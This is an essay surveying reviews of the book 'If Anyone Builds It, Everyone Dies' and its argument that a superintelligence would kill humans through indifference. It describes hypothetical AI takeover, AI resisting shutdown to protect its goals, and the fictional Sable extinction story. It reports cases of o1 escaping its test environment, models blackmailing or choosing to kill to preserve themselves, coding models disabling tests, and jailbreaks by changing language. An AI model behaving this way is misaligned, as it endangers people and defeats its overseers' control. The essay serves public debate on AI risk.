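# How reviewers received the argument in "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" that AI would kill through indifference

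## What the book says a superintelligence would do to us, and why

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a book about the dangers of artificial intelligence for readers with no background in the field. Little, Brown published it on 16 September 2025 under the subtitle *Why Superhuman AI Would Kill Us All*, and it became a New York Times bestseller. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. Soares, who earlier worked at Microsoft and Google, is its president. In passages that the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Book Review*, they describe MIRI as the first organised group to warn about superintelligence. They also regret that a MIRI conference introduced two founders of what became Google DeepMind to their first major funder.

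Yudkowsky and Soares define a superintelligence as an AI that outperforms all of humanity at nearly every mental task. They argue that if anyone builds one with anything like current techniques and current understanding, everyone on Earth will die. No such system existed when they wrote the book, and their argument is not about the chatbots of 2025.

Nothing in this requires the machine to hate anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that a superintelligence would kill people because its aims give no weight to their survival. This is the indifference argument, and it rests on four premises:

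1. A superintelligence will pursue aims of its own.
2. Those aims will give no weight to human welfare.
3. Pursuing them will destroy what humans live on, or will give the AI a reason to remove humans.
4. The AI will have the power to do so.

The book does not number these steps, but chapters 3 to 6 follow roughly the same order. The conclusion needs all four premises. A weak AI would be only a nuisance even if its aims were monstrous, and a powerful AI that valued people would not threaten them.

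### Where the aims would come from

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses "wanting" to describe behaviour, not feeling. Stockfish, a chess program, "wants" to win in the sense that it keeps finding moves that lead to a win, whatever its opponent tries. The book argues that training for success tends to produce this kind of wanting, because a system that keeps pushing towards an outcome completes more tasks than one that gives up. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who reproduced, and this produced creatures full of preferences, even though it never selected directly for wanting food or shelter.

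One of their examples is o1, a model that OpenAI tested in 2024. Soares described the case to Mounk in *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*. Testers told o1 to steal secret files from several servers, but they had mistakenly left one switched off, which made that part of the task impossible. The model found a way out of its test environment, started the server, and added a command that made it output the file. Soares called this the very beginning of goal-oriented behaviour, and said that such behaviour arises without extra effort when developers train an AI to solve problems. The episode is better evidence that o1 was persistent than that it acted independently, since it was still pursuing the goal the testers had set.

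Chapter 4, "You Don't Get What You Train For", explains why the book expects an AI's aims to drift away from its developers'. Hiscott (2025), in *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"*, describes how an automated process repeatedly adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs improve. The process rewards behaviour, and nobody writes the AI's aims into it, so different inner drives can produce the same behaviour.

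The book's main comparison is with human evolution. A taste for sugar once led people to energy-rich food, but when they gained more control over their surroundings, they invented sucralose, which satisfies the taste and provides no energy. Similarly, an AI that learned to win human approval might, with more power, drug people so that they express happiness, or it might pursue something much further from what its makers intended. The book calls it "vanishingly unlikely" that a mature AI's preferences would match ours, whatever training it had received (p. 74). These preferences are alien aims, meaning goals that training produces by accident and that differ from what the developers, or any human, would want.

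"No weight" in the second premise is a slight simplification, because the authors allow that an AI's preferences could turn out a little human-like. MIRI's *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* answers its title question with "Not in the way that matters."

### Chapter 5 and its five hopes

Chapter 5, "Its Favorite Things", contains the argument that an AI with alien aims would end up killing us. It opens with a parable about intelligent, bird-like aliens who care a great deal about keeping a prime number of stones in their nests. Humans don't do this in their homes, and Yudkowsky and Soares write that most other species wouldn't either, because there are so many other things to want (p. 82). They argue that a powerful AI built by present methods would have no more interest in a future full of happy, free people than we have in keeping a prime number of stones. They think this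 is as easy to predict as a losing lottery ticket.

A commenter in *IABIED misc discussion thread*, on the forum LessWrong, objected that although a narrow target is easier to miss than a broad one, this does not show that the developers will miss it. The objection is fair to the parable taken alone, which illustrates only how small the target is. The reason for expecting a miss has to come from the account of training in chapter 4.

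The authors do think a machine could care. Near the end of the chapter, they write that a mechanical mind could feel joy, in lines that Huntington (2026) quotes at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a review for the journal Family Medicine. But they say its makers would have to craft it carefully to have that ability, because such qualities are not the most efficient way to get things done.

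Much of the chapter deals with a different hope, that an AI with no affection for people might still have some reason to keep them. Page 84 lists five versions of this hope, and the authors reject each one.

- Humans might be useful. A superintelligence would find better substitutes, the authors reply, much as people found for horses.
- Humans might be good trading partners. The hope has respectable economics behind it: under the principle of comparative advantage, a party that is better at everything still gains by trading with a weaker one. The book's answer, in the course notes of Dineen (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies (Chapters 5 & 6)*, is that the machine could produce more than humans do with very little power. It would do better to put the resources that keep a person alive to work itself.
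- The AI might need humans, for instance to keep its electricity running. It would need them only until it had built machines to do the job.
- Humans might make good pets. If people did satisfy some taste of the AI's, it could design something that satisfied the taste better. MIRI's *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* adds that even an AI that did find humans fascinating, or valued them as relics, would probably treat them horribly.
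- The AI might simply leave humans alone. It would not, because it could get more of what it wants by not doing so.

MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 5* gives two points as central to its answers: humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about them even a little. Together, these points rule out the hopes that an AI would find humans useful, trade with them, need them or keep them as pets. The hope that it would leave humans alone is harder to dismiss, because the AI would only have to go elsewhere. To answer it, Yudkowsky and Soares have to show that the AI would lose something by sparing humans, and say what that is.

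### Malice, side effects and pre-emption

Malice means wanting humans to suffer or die for its own sake. An AI acts from malice if it releases a lethal virus because its goal is to kill humans.

Side-effect killing means causing people's deaths by taking the land, matter, energy or air they need and using it for something else. For example, people would starve if an AI covered the world's farmland with power plants.

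Pre-emptive killing means that the AI kills humans, without hatred, because they might switch it off or build a rival to it. In this case the AI releases the same lethal virus, but because a laboratory is about to finish a second superintelligence. The act looks exactly like a malicious one, so a scene of deliberate killing is not in itself evidence of malice.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would kill us as a side effect of pursuing its goals and to pre-empt threats from us, not out of malice. Hiscott's summary illustrates the side effect with orangutans. Most people bear them no ill will and would be glad to see them thrive, but people still destroy their forests because they want the land. Mowshowitz's digest of chapter 5 adds that an AI that kept humans alive could not let the Earth overheat while it generated more energy. Mowshowitz also gives the pre-emptive reasons,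 which are that humans might set off nuclear weapons or build another superintelligence. On the off switch, Dineen quotes page 86, where Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI would not "share our evolved love of freedom or our evolved fear of death". It would object to losing power only because it could not reach its goals without it.

Soares had set out the two motives more fully in a 2023 post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, which deals only with an AI that is truly indifferent to humanity. Soares argued that the biosphere holds a lot of energy, and that burning it would let the AI carry out its plans faster. An early start matters to an AI that wants to spread through space, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach.

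A natural objection is that Earth has very little energy compared with what is available elsewhere. Soares replied that if the AI enclosed the sun to collect its energy, Earth would freeze even if the biosphere were left untouched. He also argued that an indifferent AI would not have to choose between the sun and the biosphere. It would take both, because the biosphere contains more energy than the AI would need to spend extracting it.

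Soares brought in pre-emption only after that. He argued that humans who had just built one superintelligence could build another, which might be a real problem for the first. Taking humans apart would probably be easier than making all of the AI's infrastructure robust against whatever they built next. Soares called the answer "overdetermined" because either of the two reasons would be sufficient.

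The two reasons are independent. Humans would occupy land the AI could use even if they posed no threat, and they could build a rival AI even if their land were worthless. A reviewer who says the AI would kill people only to protect itself therefore leaves out half of Yudkowsky and Soares's case, and one who says it would kill out of hatred attributes to them a claim they deny. The publisher's description of Yudkowsky and Soares makes the second mistake more likely, because it refers to AI goals "that put them in conflict with us" and to a superintelligence that would crush humanity.

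Chapter 6, "We'd Lose", covers how a superintelligence could act on its motives. One doubt the chapter addresses, according to MIRI's *Resources for Chapter 6*, is how a program inside a computer could threaten anyone. Yudkowsky and Soares answer on page 95 that an AI is no more stuck in a computer than humans are stuck in a brain. They say it could pay people, blackmail them, or break into the systems that run critical infrastructure, and later it could control robots. They cite Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X, which came to hold more than $50 million in cryptocurrency after it asked its audience for money to hire a server.

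Yudkowsky and Soares decline to predict how a superintelligence would cause human extinction. They claim to be confident that it would win a contest with humanity, just as anyone can be sure that Stockfish will beat a human at chess without knowing its moves in advance. The middle of the book tells one extinction story, about an AI called Sable, as an illustration, not a forecast.

### The atoms slogan

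The argument was circulating as a single sentence long before 2025. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in the Oxford University Press collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, that an AI needs no feelings about people, warm or hostile, to be deadly to them, because they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". A draft of the chapter existed by June 2006, when Yudkowsky answered a critic of it in *Re: Two draft papers* (2006), a message to several mailing lists.

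The sentence originally followed a passage on molecular nanotechnology, which means building things at the scale of molecules. An AI with that technology could rearrange all the matter in the solar system to suit its goal. Yudkowsky argued that this would be fatal unless the AI chose the rearrangement with its effects on people and other living things specifically in mind.

The economist Bryan Caplan published a later version of the argument by Yudkowsky on Econlib (2016). Its example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI need not hate anyone, but each human it leaves alive means fewer paperclips, so "leaving you alive represents an opportunity cost". Yudkowsky classed this as instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals have reason to seek the same means, such as resources and self-improvement.

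Both versions of the slogan describe only killing as a side effect, and neither mentions rivals or off switches. Soares's 2023 post quotes the slogan at the start and adds the danger of a second superintelligence separately. Someone who knows the argument only from the slogan could easily mistake the book's passages about pre-emptive killing for a change in the argument.

### How the authors put it outside the book

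MIRI's communications team assembled an online supplement to the book, with questions and answers for each chapter. One entry, *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, says that if people rush to build an AI cleverer than themselves, it will most likely use up the Earth as raw material for some goal of its own and wipe out humanity in the process. It adds that the book's title does not express "complete certitude". It compares the title to shouting a warning to a friend who is lifting a vial of poison that they will die, which is still the right warning even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save them.

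This concession is smaller than it may seem, because the same entry calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone than that it keeps anyone alive. Still, it is softer than page 7 of the book, where the authors write flatly that everyone "will die". A critic who reads the title as a claim of certainty is arguing against a position the authors have disowned.

Soares makes the same argument in interviews. He told Mounk that the death of everybody on the planet was "the most likely outcome". On Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), the host, Spencer Greenberg, offered the summary that powerful minds without good intentions towards us might harm us, for instance by killing us. Soares accepted the gist but thought "might" was too weak. He said that if AIs don't care about people at all and are using the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend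 to die as a side effect". That short answer omits the pre-emptive motive, as does the slogan.

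## Which motive reviewers reported: indifference, self-defence or hostility

Reviewers rarely got the motive wrong. Most who explained why a superintelligence would kill people reported that it would do so without hating them, though several gave only one of the book's two reasons. The clearest error, in the New Statesman, was about consciousness rather than hatred. Some reviewers gave no motive, and others attacked the book for its tone or its lack of evidence.

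The reason a reviewer gives for the killing shows whether they misread the book. A phrase such as "wants to kill us" is not enough on its own, because an AI that killed humans to stop them building a rival would also want them dead, though without malice.

### Reviewers who reported indifference

In *More Was Possible*, her review for Asterisk magazine, Clara Collier writes that a superintelligence "will inevitably want to kill us all". She then rules out malice, explaining that the AI's values would warp beyond recognition as it rapidly improved itself, and that keeping humans alive would not be the most efficient way to get whatever it ended up wanting. She adds the atoms slogan in brackets.

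Collier is summarising MIRI's worldview as presented in blog posts and papers from about 2005 to 2008, and thinks the same worldview makes up roughly the first two-thirds of the book. That may be why the summary, like the slogan, leaves out rival AIs and off switches.

Collier also lists the five hopes from chapter 5, wording one as the hope that the AI "might not care enough to kill us". In that wording, indifference would protect people. Collier finds some of the book's replies to these hopes good and others less convincing, without saying which, and complains mainly that everyone could have had the same exchange in 2008. Collier disagrees with the book about earlier steps in the argument, namely whether training would produce alien aims and whether there would be a fast takeoff (a sudden jump in AI ability from below human level to far above it).

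Kelsey Piper, who has argued with Yudkowsky for years, reviewed the book for The Argument in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*. Piper finds three explicit premises in the book, one of which is that a superintelligent AI will almost surely want something that destroys us "as a side effect". Piper's examples are an AI that uses up the oxygen in the atmosphere, one whose work gives off a lot of waste heat, and one that makes sure nobody builds another AI.

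Piper reports both motives, killing as a side effect and pre-emptive killing, and writes that AIs "don't need to hate us". Piper found this part of the book convincing. The same review describes safety researchers as trying to discover whether AIs "want to kill us", so that phrase alone is weak evidence that a reviewer thought the book predicted hostility.

Danyl McLauchlan (2025), in *Book of the Day*, a review for the New Zealand magazine The Listener, contrasts the book with a century of science fiction in which humans fight the machine and usually win. In the book's scenario there is no war, McLauchlan writes: "We just die." We might die when the AI turns the planet's organic matter into computing resources, or when it boils the oceans away by using them as coolant. We would certainly die once it had surrounded the sun with energy collectors and left the Earth in darkness. In each case,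 the AI kills people as a side effect of something else it is doing. McLauchlan never says that it would kill people to stop rivals or to avoid being switched off.

McLauchlan also objects that if technological progress tends to produce machines that enclose stars for their energy, the night sky should be dark, yet we still see stars. This objection applies only to this version of the motive. The visible stars are some evidence that such machines are not common, but they would count heavily against the book only if many other civilisations had been near enough and early enough to build one.

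The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who read the book in draft, described an AI that would kill everyone "in pursuit of whatever strange goal it ended up with".

### The Guardian's self-defence version

David Shariatmadari, the Guardian's nonfiction books editor, reviewed the book on 22 September 2025 and recommended it to anyone who cares about the future. His review opens with humans dying as a side effect, because the oceans boil or the AI puts the atoms in their bodies to another use. But he presents the core of the argument as self-defence, in which the AI values its own survival and so has to stop humans from shutting it down or building rivals.

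Reviews that give self-defence as the motive are accurate but incomplete, since pre-emption is one of the book's two reasons why AI would kill people. The argument is weaker if it rests on self-defence alone. An AI too powerful for humans to threaten would then have no reason to kill them, and people might hope to stay safe by promising to leave it alone. Neither point is reassuring if the AI wants the farmland or the sunlight.

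Saying that the AI values its survival can also mislead, because in the book it values survival only as a way to reach its goals. Someone who takes survival to be a separate instinct could conclude that developers need only leave it out. In the book's account there is no separate instinct to remove, because almost any goal gives an AI a reason to keep running.

By the same standard, McLauchlan's account is partial in the opposite direction.

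Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* includes both indifference and self-defence. The libertarian magazine's reviewer describes the danger as "an indifferent optimizer" that would raze the world, which fairly describes killing as a side effect. But in the reviewer's step-by-step summary, the AI pursues its alien goals and kills people only when they get in the way: "When we interfere, it will eliminate us." In the book, people would die even if they never interfered. This difference matters little to the review's conclusion, because the reviewer rejects the argument at an earlier step, on the ground that a system can predict the world without being an agent that acts on it.

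### Looking for a machine that hates us

In *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, published in the New Statesman, Gareth Watkins (2025) mistakenly describes Sable, the AI in the book's extinction story, as a model that "becomes conscious" and begins reducing the human population with engineered pandemics. Yudkowsky and Soares write in their online supplement, under the heading *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, that the book "doesn't discuss machine consciousness at all". By "conscious" they mean having subjective experience. Their best guess is that a superintelligence would work without it, much as a robot arm works without blood, but they add that this guess is not important to the book's argument.

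They overstate this a little, since chapter 5 allows that a mechanical mind could feel joy. A generous reader might also take Watkins to mean self-awareness, and the authors do expect a superintelligence to be extremely good at modelling itself. Still, the word changes the story, because if a machine wakes up and then starts killing, the awakening looks like the cause. In the book, the machine kills because it is very capable and pursues goals that don't include people.

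Piper's summary of the same story gives a reason that Watkins leaves out. The AI, which has already explored many ways of gaining power, releases a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, because it knows that humanity will depend on it for the cures. This plan doesn't require the AI to be hostile.

Watkins does not claim that the AI hates people, either. The review likens it to Cthulhu, the monster invented by the horror writer H. P. Lovecraft, and says its only interaction with humanity is to wipe us out, but that passage gives no motive. Later, Watkins writes that Yudkowsky's AI "just wants to convert matter into infinite paperclips or the like", which is the most familiar form of the indifference argument.

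Watkins's deeper objection is that the AI is less inhuman than Yudkowsky means it to be, because it wants to go on existing. Watkins traces the whole book to Yudkowsky's horror of death, and quotes the eulogy Yudkowsky wrote for a brother who died in 2004, aged 19. The eulogy shows how strongly Yudkowsky feels about death, but it isn't needed to explain why the AI would stop people switching it off.

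Two other writers used language that implies hostility, but not to explain what the AI would want. Steven Levy, writing in Wired in September 2025, referred to "the idea that software will murder us all", which implies intent. Sigal Samuel's essay for Vox, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview*, describes Yudkowsky as having spent two decades trying to keep superintelligence from "turning against us", which suggests betrayal.

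Samuel writes about the clash between people who expect extinction and people who think AI is a normal technology to which society will adapt. Samuel found both cases compelling, and took this as a sign that the two camps differ in their worldviews as well as in their arguments. The essay also reports that Yudkowsky has put the odds that a superintelligence would kill everyone at 99.5 percent, and that Soares told Samuel "above 95 percent".

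### Reviews that give no motive

In *The end is nigh*, a review for the Spectator, James Ball (2025) says that an AI might have different values from ours. He gives no reason why such an AI would kill anyone, and complains that the book skips that step. *Book Review*, in the AI newsletter Transformer, describes goals that would "differ from and conflict with our own". Its reviewer does not mention malice, and thinks the authors fail to explain why those goals would have to end in extermination. The word "conflict", which the publisher also uses, could suggest two sides fighting, when the authors mean that one side would barely notice the other.

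"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" does offer an explanation of AI's motive, whether or not that explanation is good enough. MIRI's page for chapter 5 lists "What motive would AI have for wiping us out?" first among the questions that the book itself addresses. Transformer's reviewer judged the answer unsatisfactory, as a reviewer may fairly do. Ball's review does not tell readers that the book contains an answer.

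Ball writes that the first people Sable targets are AI researchers, "of course". This detail fits the pre-emptive motive well, because AI researchers are the people best able to build a rival. Ball's sarcasm makes the choice of target sound like vanity on the authors' part, and a reader could also take it for revenge.

### Reviewers who rejected the book on other grounds

Stephen Marche reviewed the book for the New York Times on 27 August 2025, almost three weeks before publication. He compared it to a Scientology manual and likened reading it to being stuck in a room with irritating college students on their first mushroom trip. The physicist Max Tegmark called it the most important book of the decade. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, cited both opinions in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?* and thought the truth lay somewhere in between.

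Grace Byron, in the Washington Post on 28 September, called the book a polemic with vague instructions rather than a manual. She accepted that Yudkowsky and Soares are experts, but thought the book felt like the work of "two aggrieved patriarchs tired of being ignored". Marche's and Byron's remarks about manner could be fair without making the AI's supposed motive less plausible.

Adam Becker's criticism in The Atlantic is more serious because it is about evidence. Becker wrote *More Everything Forever*, about Silicon Valley's ambitions for the future of humanity. In "The Useful Idiots of AI Doomsaying", Becker dismisses the case as "flat assertions and shaky analogies" and finds no evidence-based scientific argument in it. Becker thinks Yudkowsky and Soares are sincere, unlike many of the loudest voices on AI, but "just wrong".

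If Becker is right about the analogies, the indifference argument is weaker too, because it relies on human evolution and on the birds and their stones. But analogies can fail in different places, so each has to be checked separately. A bad comparison between sucralose and AI training would weaken the case that AI would have alien aims, but it would not show that an AI with such aims would spare anyone.

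Becker discussed the book again in a video conversation with the writer Dave Karpf. In the highlights, *Here Lies Humanity, Dead by Fancy Autocomplete*, Karpf says that the basic problem is in the book's first part, and that the authors dismiss the task of defining intelligence there. The book does define intelligence, as the work of predicting and steering the world. Reason's reviewer quotes this definition and makes nearly the opposite complaint, that it is so strong that it assumes the conclusion.

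Becker also objects that people who predict that superintelligence will destroy humanity "serve the same interests" as people who expect it to solve all our problems. Russell Johnson, a scholar of religion at the University of Chicago, makes a related argument in Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*. Johnson describes a Super Bowl advertisement that promotes Alexa+ by showing the assistant killing the actor Chris Hemsworth in several different ways. Visions of an AI apocalypse, Johnson argues, likewise make the technology seem powerful and inevitable, and persuade some people to make sure that they are the ones who control it.

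The warnings may well be good advertising, but they could also be correct, so their advertising value is no evidence about what a superintelligence would do. Piper, for one, does not think the companies are bluffing. Piper set aside the authors' personalities and the politics of AI to ask only whether the book's central claim was correct, and says some of the people trying to build superintelligence truly believe it would be good for "superior" AIs to replace humans.

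## Whether an AI's aims would leave humans out

The first two premises of the indifference argument are that a superintelligence will pursue aims of its own, and that those aims will give no weight to human welfare. Some reviewers doubted that a very capable AI must have aims at all. Others expected such an AI to have aims but thought these might be closer to human ones than the book allows. Several accepted most of the reasoning behind the premises and objected only to how sure Yudkowsky and Soares are.

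Yudkowsky and Soares expect alien aims because modern AIs are "grown, not crafted". They compare training with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar that they now satisfy with sucralose. Scott Alexander makes the comparison more broadly in his review of 11 September 2025 on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet people today want to discover quantum gravity, reach enlightenment or get another hit of fentanyl. Alexander writes that these wants can be explained afterwards, but nobody could really have predicted them.

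In Chapter 4, Yudkowsky and Soares apply the idea to Mink, an imaginary chatbot whose makers train it to keep users chatting. They describe several versions of its future. In the simplest, which they call a toy example, a superintelligent Mink cages people and forces them to chat and express delight. With "one minor complication", Mink prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills all humans and talks to AIs it has built. In the next version, strings of nonsense set off its engagement detector more strongly than conversation does, much as opioids set off a person's sense of reward. In the last, it prefers angry partners. Yudkowsky and Soares expect real training to produce many such complications.

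In the first version, Mink needs people, so it is not indifferent to them. Indifference arises only when something else satisfies the same drive better. The book makes the same point in response to the hope that humans would make good pets.

The story also explains why the authors put little trust in AI's good behaviour today. While Mink is weak, it says it wants good conversations with humans, because that keeps its makers happy. It may even say this sincerely, just as a person who had never heard of opioids would sincerely say they wanted ordinary pleasures.

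### Whether a superintelligence would want anything

Reason's reviewer thinks Yudkowsky and Soares derive their first premise from their definition of intelligence, which includes steering the world as well as predicting it, and anything that steers the world is already acting on it. The reviewer answers that understanding and acting are separate abilities. An economist can understand markets without directing them, and Google Maps can predict a journey time but can't drive the car. In the reviewer's view, language models only predict, and when companies turn them into agents, the parts that set goals and make plans are conventional software that engineers wrote and can inspect.

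The definition matters less than this suggests. A LessWrong *Book Review* quotes the book's fuller version, in which a superintelligence is far better than any human at almost every kind of steering and prediction. The "It" in the title is therefore a machine that does both. The definition doesn't show that a machine that only predicts would be dangerous, but the book's argument doesn't require that, as long as somebody builds a machine that also steers.

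The reviewer's description of agents is also wrong for models like o1. When o1 started the server its testers had left switched off, it was not following a plan an engineer had written.

The authors argue online that accurate prediction sometimes requires experiments, and therefore some steering. Reason's reviewer has a good answer, which is that a weather model that could run experiments would make better forecasts but would not control the weather. So a brilliant predictor with no aims may be logically possible, though that doesn't settle whether companies would stop at building one.

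In The Argument, Kelsey Piper finds two premises that the book relies on but barely defends, besides its three explicit ones. One, about policy, is that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. The other is that nobody can soon build a superintelligence without also giving it the power to develop and pursue long-term goals. Piper thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about this second premise. People who aren't worried mostly imagine a much better ChatGPT, which could help cure cancer and would have no plans of its own, rather than a hostile machine that they would outwit.

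Piper wanted the book to defend the assumption but did not call it false. Companies want "AI employees" that can act independently, and even answering a question can require planning research and recovering from errors. Piper guessed that current projects would produce AIs that are superintelligent in some respects and far from it in others. As Piper says, this means accepting the claim in the book's title while betting that no one will build "it", so it does not dispute the indifference argument.

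Collier said in September 2025 that current AIs struggled to form goals and carry out long-term plans. That is out of date, and it offered little reassurance even then, because Collier added in the same sentence that every major AI lab was trying to give them this ability.

The newsletter Changing Lanes made the most detailed attack on the first premise. Its *Book Review* describes the book's argument as a chain that fails if any link fails, and finds the weak link in chapter 3, which tries to show in roughly 2,500 words that AIs trained for general skills will come to want things. The chapter uses the example of a robotaxi. A taxi that has memorised the turns from Toronto's city hall to the airport will be lost in Los Angeles, so developers would do better to train it to model any city's streets and plan its own route. According to the reviewer, the authors conclude that such flexibility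 requires real preferences. The reviewer sees no reason to think so, and argues that the taxi can find a way round a closed road without wanting anything, just as a chess program can defend its queen. The reviewer adds that a system without real wants wouldn't care if someone switched it off.

Part of this criticism does not apply to the book, which uses "wanting" to describe behaviour. A system that is very good at getting round obstacles might also get round its off switch, whether or not it cares. But the reviewer is right that something is missing, because the first premise requires an AI to carry goals of its own from one task to the next and protect them from change. A taxi that keeps trying to reach the airport is pursuing its passenger's goal, so it is not an example of that, and neither is o1.

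The reviewer partly conceded the point when Changing Lanes reposted the piece in 2026, citing an Anthropic report from the month before. As the reviewer describes it, Anthropic had models grade transcripts and told them that a negative judgment would get the transcript's author "punished". The models gave positive judgments about 74 percent of the time. Anthropic then gave the same transcripts to the models, which had no memory of the earlier exercise, and told them that a positive judgment would bring the punishment. Positive judgments fell to 3 percent. The reviewer concluded that these models were "steering by anticipated consequences", which was "a gesture toward" a goal but not yet a goal.

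Those figures strongly suggest that the models were taking the punishment into account, which supports the first premise a little. The finding fits the second premise less well, because a grader that skews its verdicts to spare someone else is acting as if it were merciful, which is very human.

### Whether the aims would be alien

Collier's main criticism of the second premise is that growing an AI may make it more like us. The most capable models learn from human writing, which carries human values and ways of thinking. When models have acted against people's interests, Collier argues, the motives have been easy to recognise. Chatbots flatter users into dependency because flattery increases engagement, which makes money. The book's example of something alien is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which flew into a jealous rage after it failed to break up a New York Times journalist's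 marriage. Jealousy is a familiar human emotion, and developers have become fairly good at preventing such outbursts. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users when Collier wrote, and open hostility like Sydney's was extremely rare.

The flattery example supports Collier's argument less than the jealousy example does. The easily recognisable motive in it is the company's wish for profit, and the story of Mink begins with a chatbot that its makers train for engagement.

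In *Contra Collier on IABIED*, Max Harms (2025), a colleague of the book's authors at MIRI, doubted that anyone knows what Sydney's motives were, or even that Sydney was an agent. Harms also pointed to failures that involve no open hostility, such as chatbots that drive users into psychosis and coding models that quietly disable the tests they are meant to pass. Collier had written that it is well known that solutions exist for present models, and Harms offered to bet that alignment researchers would disagree if surveyed.

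Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) took the criticism further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, an essay they published on 25 November on the website of Mechanize, the AI company they founded. They have a stake in the answer, since they say their critics tell them that their work will destroy the world. In the book's main chapter on alien aims, they counted about 800 words of dialogue between two imaginary aliens and more than 1,400 words about Mink, and found effectively no empirical research.

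The best evidence Barnett and colleagues could find for the book's theory that AIs have alien drives was a list of six items in its online supplement. The list includes Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, several models choosing to kill a human to preserve themselves in an invented scenario, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheating at coding tasks, and Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares say their theory predicts this behavior. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans do all of these things, and that Hitler was a human being, so they think the list fits a theory of human drives better.

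Yudkowsky and Soares have also weakened the list themselves. They call language models "noisy sources of evidence" because developers train them to imitate people and seem friendly, so a model's friendly talk shows little about what drives it. But a model that talks like Hitler is also imitating people, so they have to discount that evidence too. The cheating is better evidence because it shows what a model does to get a result, not just which character it plays. But it shows a gap between what developers want and what they reward, which falls far short of showing that a model's aims have no place for humans.

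Barnett and colleagues compare Yudkowsky and Soares's suspicion of friendly AIs to suspecting that a co-worker who brings in homemade cookies is plotting to poison the office, which nobody should believe without specific evidence. The comparison is not quite fair, because we already know a great deal about co-workers because they are human, and whether an AI is like us inside is the point in dispute. Their complaint about testing is stronger. If weak AIs with alien aims would behave well until they had power, then good behaviour now is not evidence for or against the theory, which has to be judged on its account of training.

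That account depends heavily on comparing AI training to evolution, and the essay's best argument is against that comparison. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds little information compared with a brain and nothing that an animal learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains modern AIs, adjusts every parameter in the network directly. Barnett and colleagues therefore think it is closer to the way a brain learns than to evolution. You can be fairly sure that someone raised in a culture where everybody considers lending at interest immoral will think so too, so in that case you do get what you train for.

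This gives a reason to expect AI aims to follow training more closely than human wants follow reproduction, though how much more closely is unclear. A child who learns that lending at interest is wrong already has a human brain, which comes with a wish for other people's approval, and an AI may have nothing similar. Piper notes that developers have made some behaviour completely reliable, such as a chatbot answering four when asked for two plus two, while other behaviour keeps going wrong. Before reading the book, Piper was uncertain whether anyone could shape an AI's wants well enough to keep it from killing us, and the book did not change that. Piper's uncertainty seems about right on the evidence that reviewers discussed, and it is far from the book's "vanishingly unlikely".

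One reader of the essay on the EA Forum called alien preferences a red herring, because a human who became superintelligent would also be very dangerous, probably out of selfishness. The reader is right about the danger, but the book's argument about indifference depends on the AI having aims that don't involve people at all. An AI with human drives might instead exploit people, rule them or even hate them. Evidence that AIs have human-like motives therefore weakens the book's explanation of why AI would kill us, but it doesn't show that we would survive.

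Collier also complains that the authors' conclusion has not changed since 2008, although the technology has changed completely, and calls their thesis "selectively permeable to evidence". In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would craft AIs by hand, and expected the AIs' values to warp as they rapidly improved themselves. Developers now grow AIs instead, and the authors give this as the reason to expect alien values.

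Harms remembers the old argument differently. In Harms's account, the problem was never only a sudden shift during self-improvement, because nobody knew how to write the right values into a machine or how to write a process that would find them. Harms also quotes a recent remark by Yudkowsky that the book contains little about near misses, such as an AI that cares about love and happiness but not about music, because current methods are too crude to produce one.

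If Harms is right, reaching the same conclusion twice is not suspicious, because hand-written values and trained values could both turn out wrong for different reasons. But the reason given for trained values needs its own evidence, and having been convinced for many years of the reason given for hand-written values is not evidence for it.

### What a slower takeoff would change

Collier and Harms disagreed most about fast takeoff. Collier calls it central to the book's claim that extinction is nearly inevitable, and complains that it gets only two sentences, in the introduction. She argues that if AI improves gradually, developers will have more than one chance to get its aims right.

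Harms replied that the early steps of the argument, including the step about alien minds, do not depend on speed. Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately wrote the Sable story so that the AI cannot improve itself much until humanity has already lost control. Harms agreed that studying weaker systems helps, but considered it practice on an easier problem. Harms compared this to people detecting an asteroid late, who would know plenty about spacecraft but still have only one chance to deflect it.

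In a comment under the reply, Collier conceded that her wording had been careless. She had tried to distinguish fast takeoff from FOOM, a nickname for runaway self-improvement, and then "went with the most extreme formulation, which I now agree is not accurate". She still thought the book's argument requires a radical break between dangerous AIs and earlier ones. In the book's scenario, an AI called Sable thinks for sixteen hours overnight and gains a new ability and desire to escape.

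Another commenter objected that the book says these thoughts were not new, since models in 2024 had already considered how to avoid retraining. Collier asked why the lessons from those models would not help contain Sable. The commenter pointed to the book's examples of safeguards that failed to carry over, such as chatbots that refused to give drug recipes in English but gave them in Portuguese. Collier found this more persuasive than the book's claim that "deep" capabilities would defeat "shallow" tricks, which she thought relied on its adjectives to settle the question.

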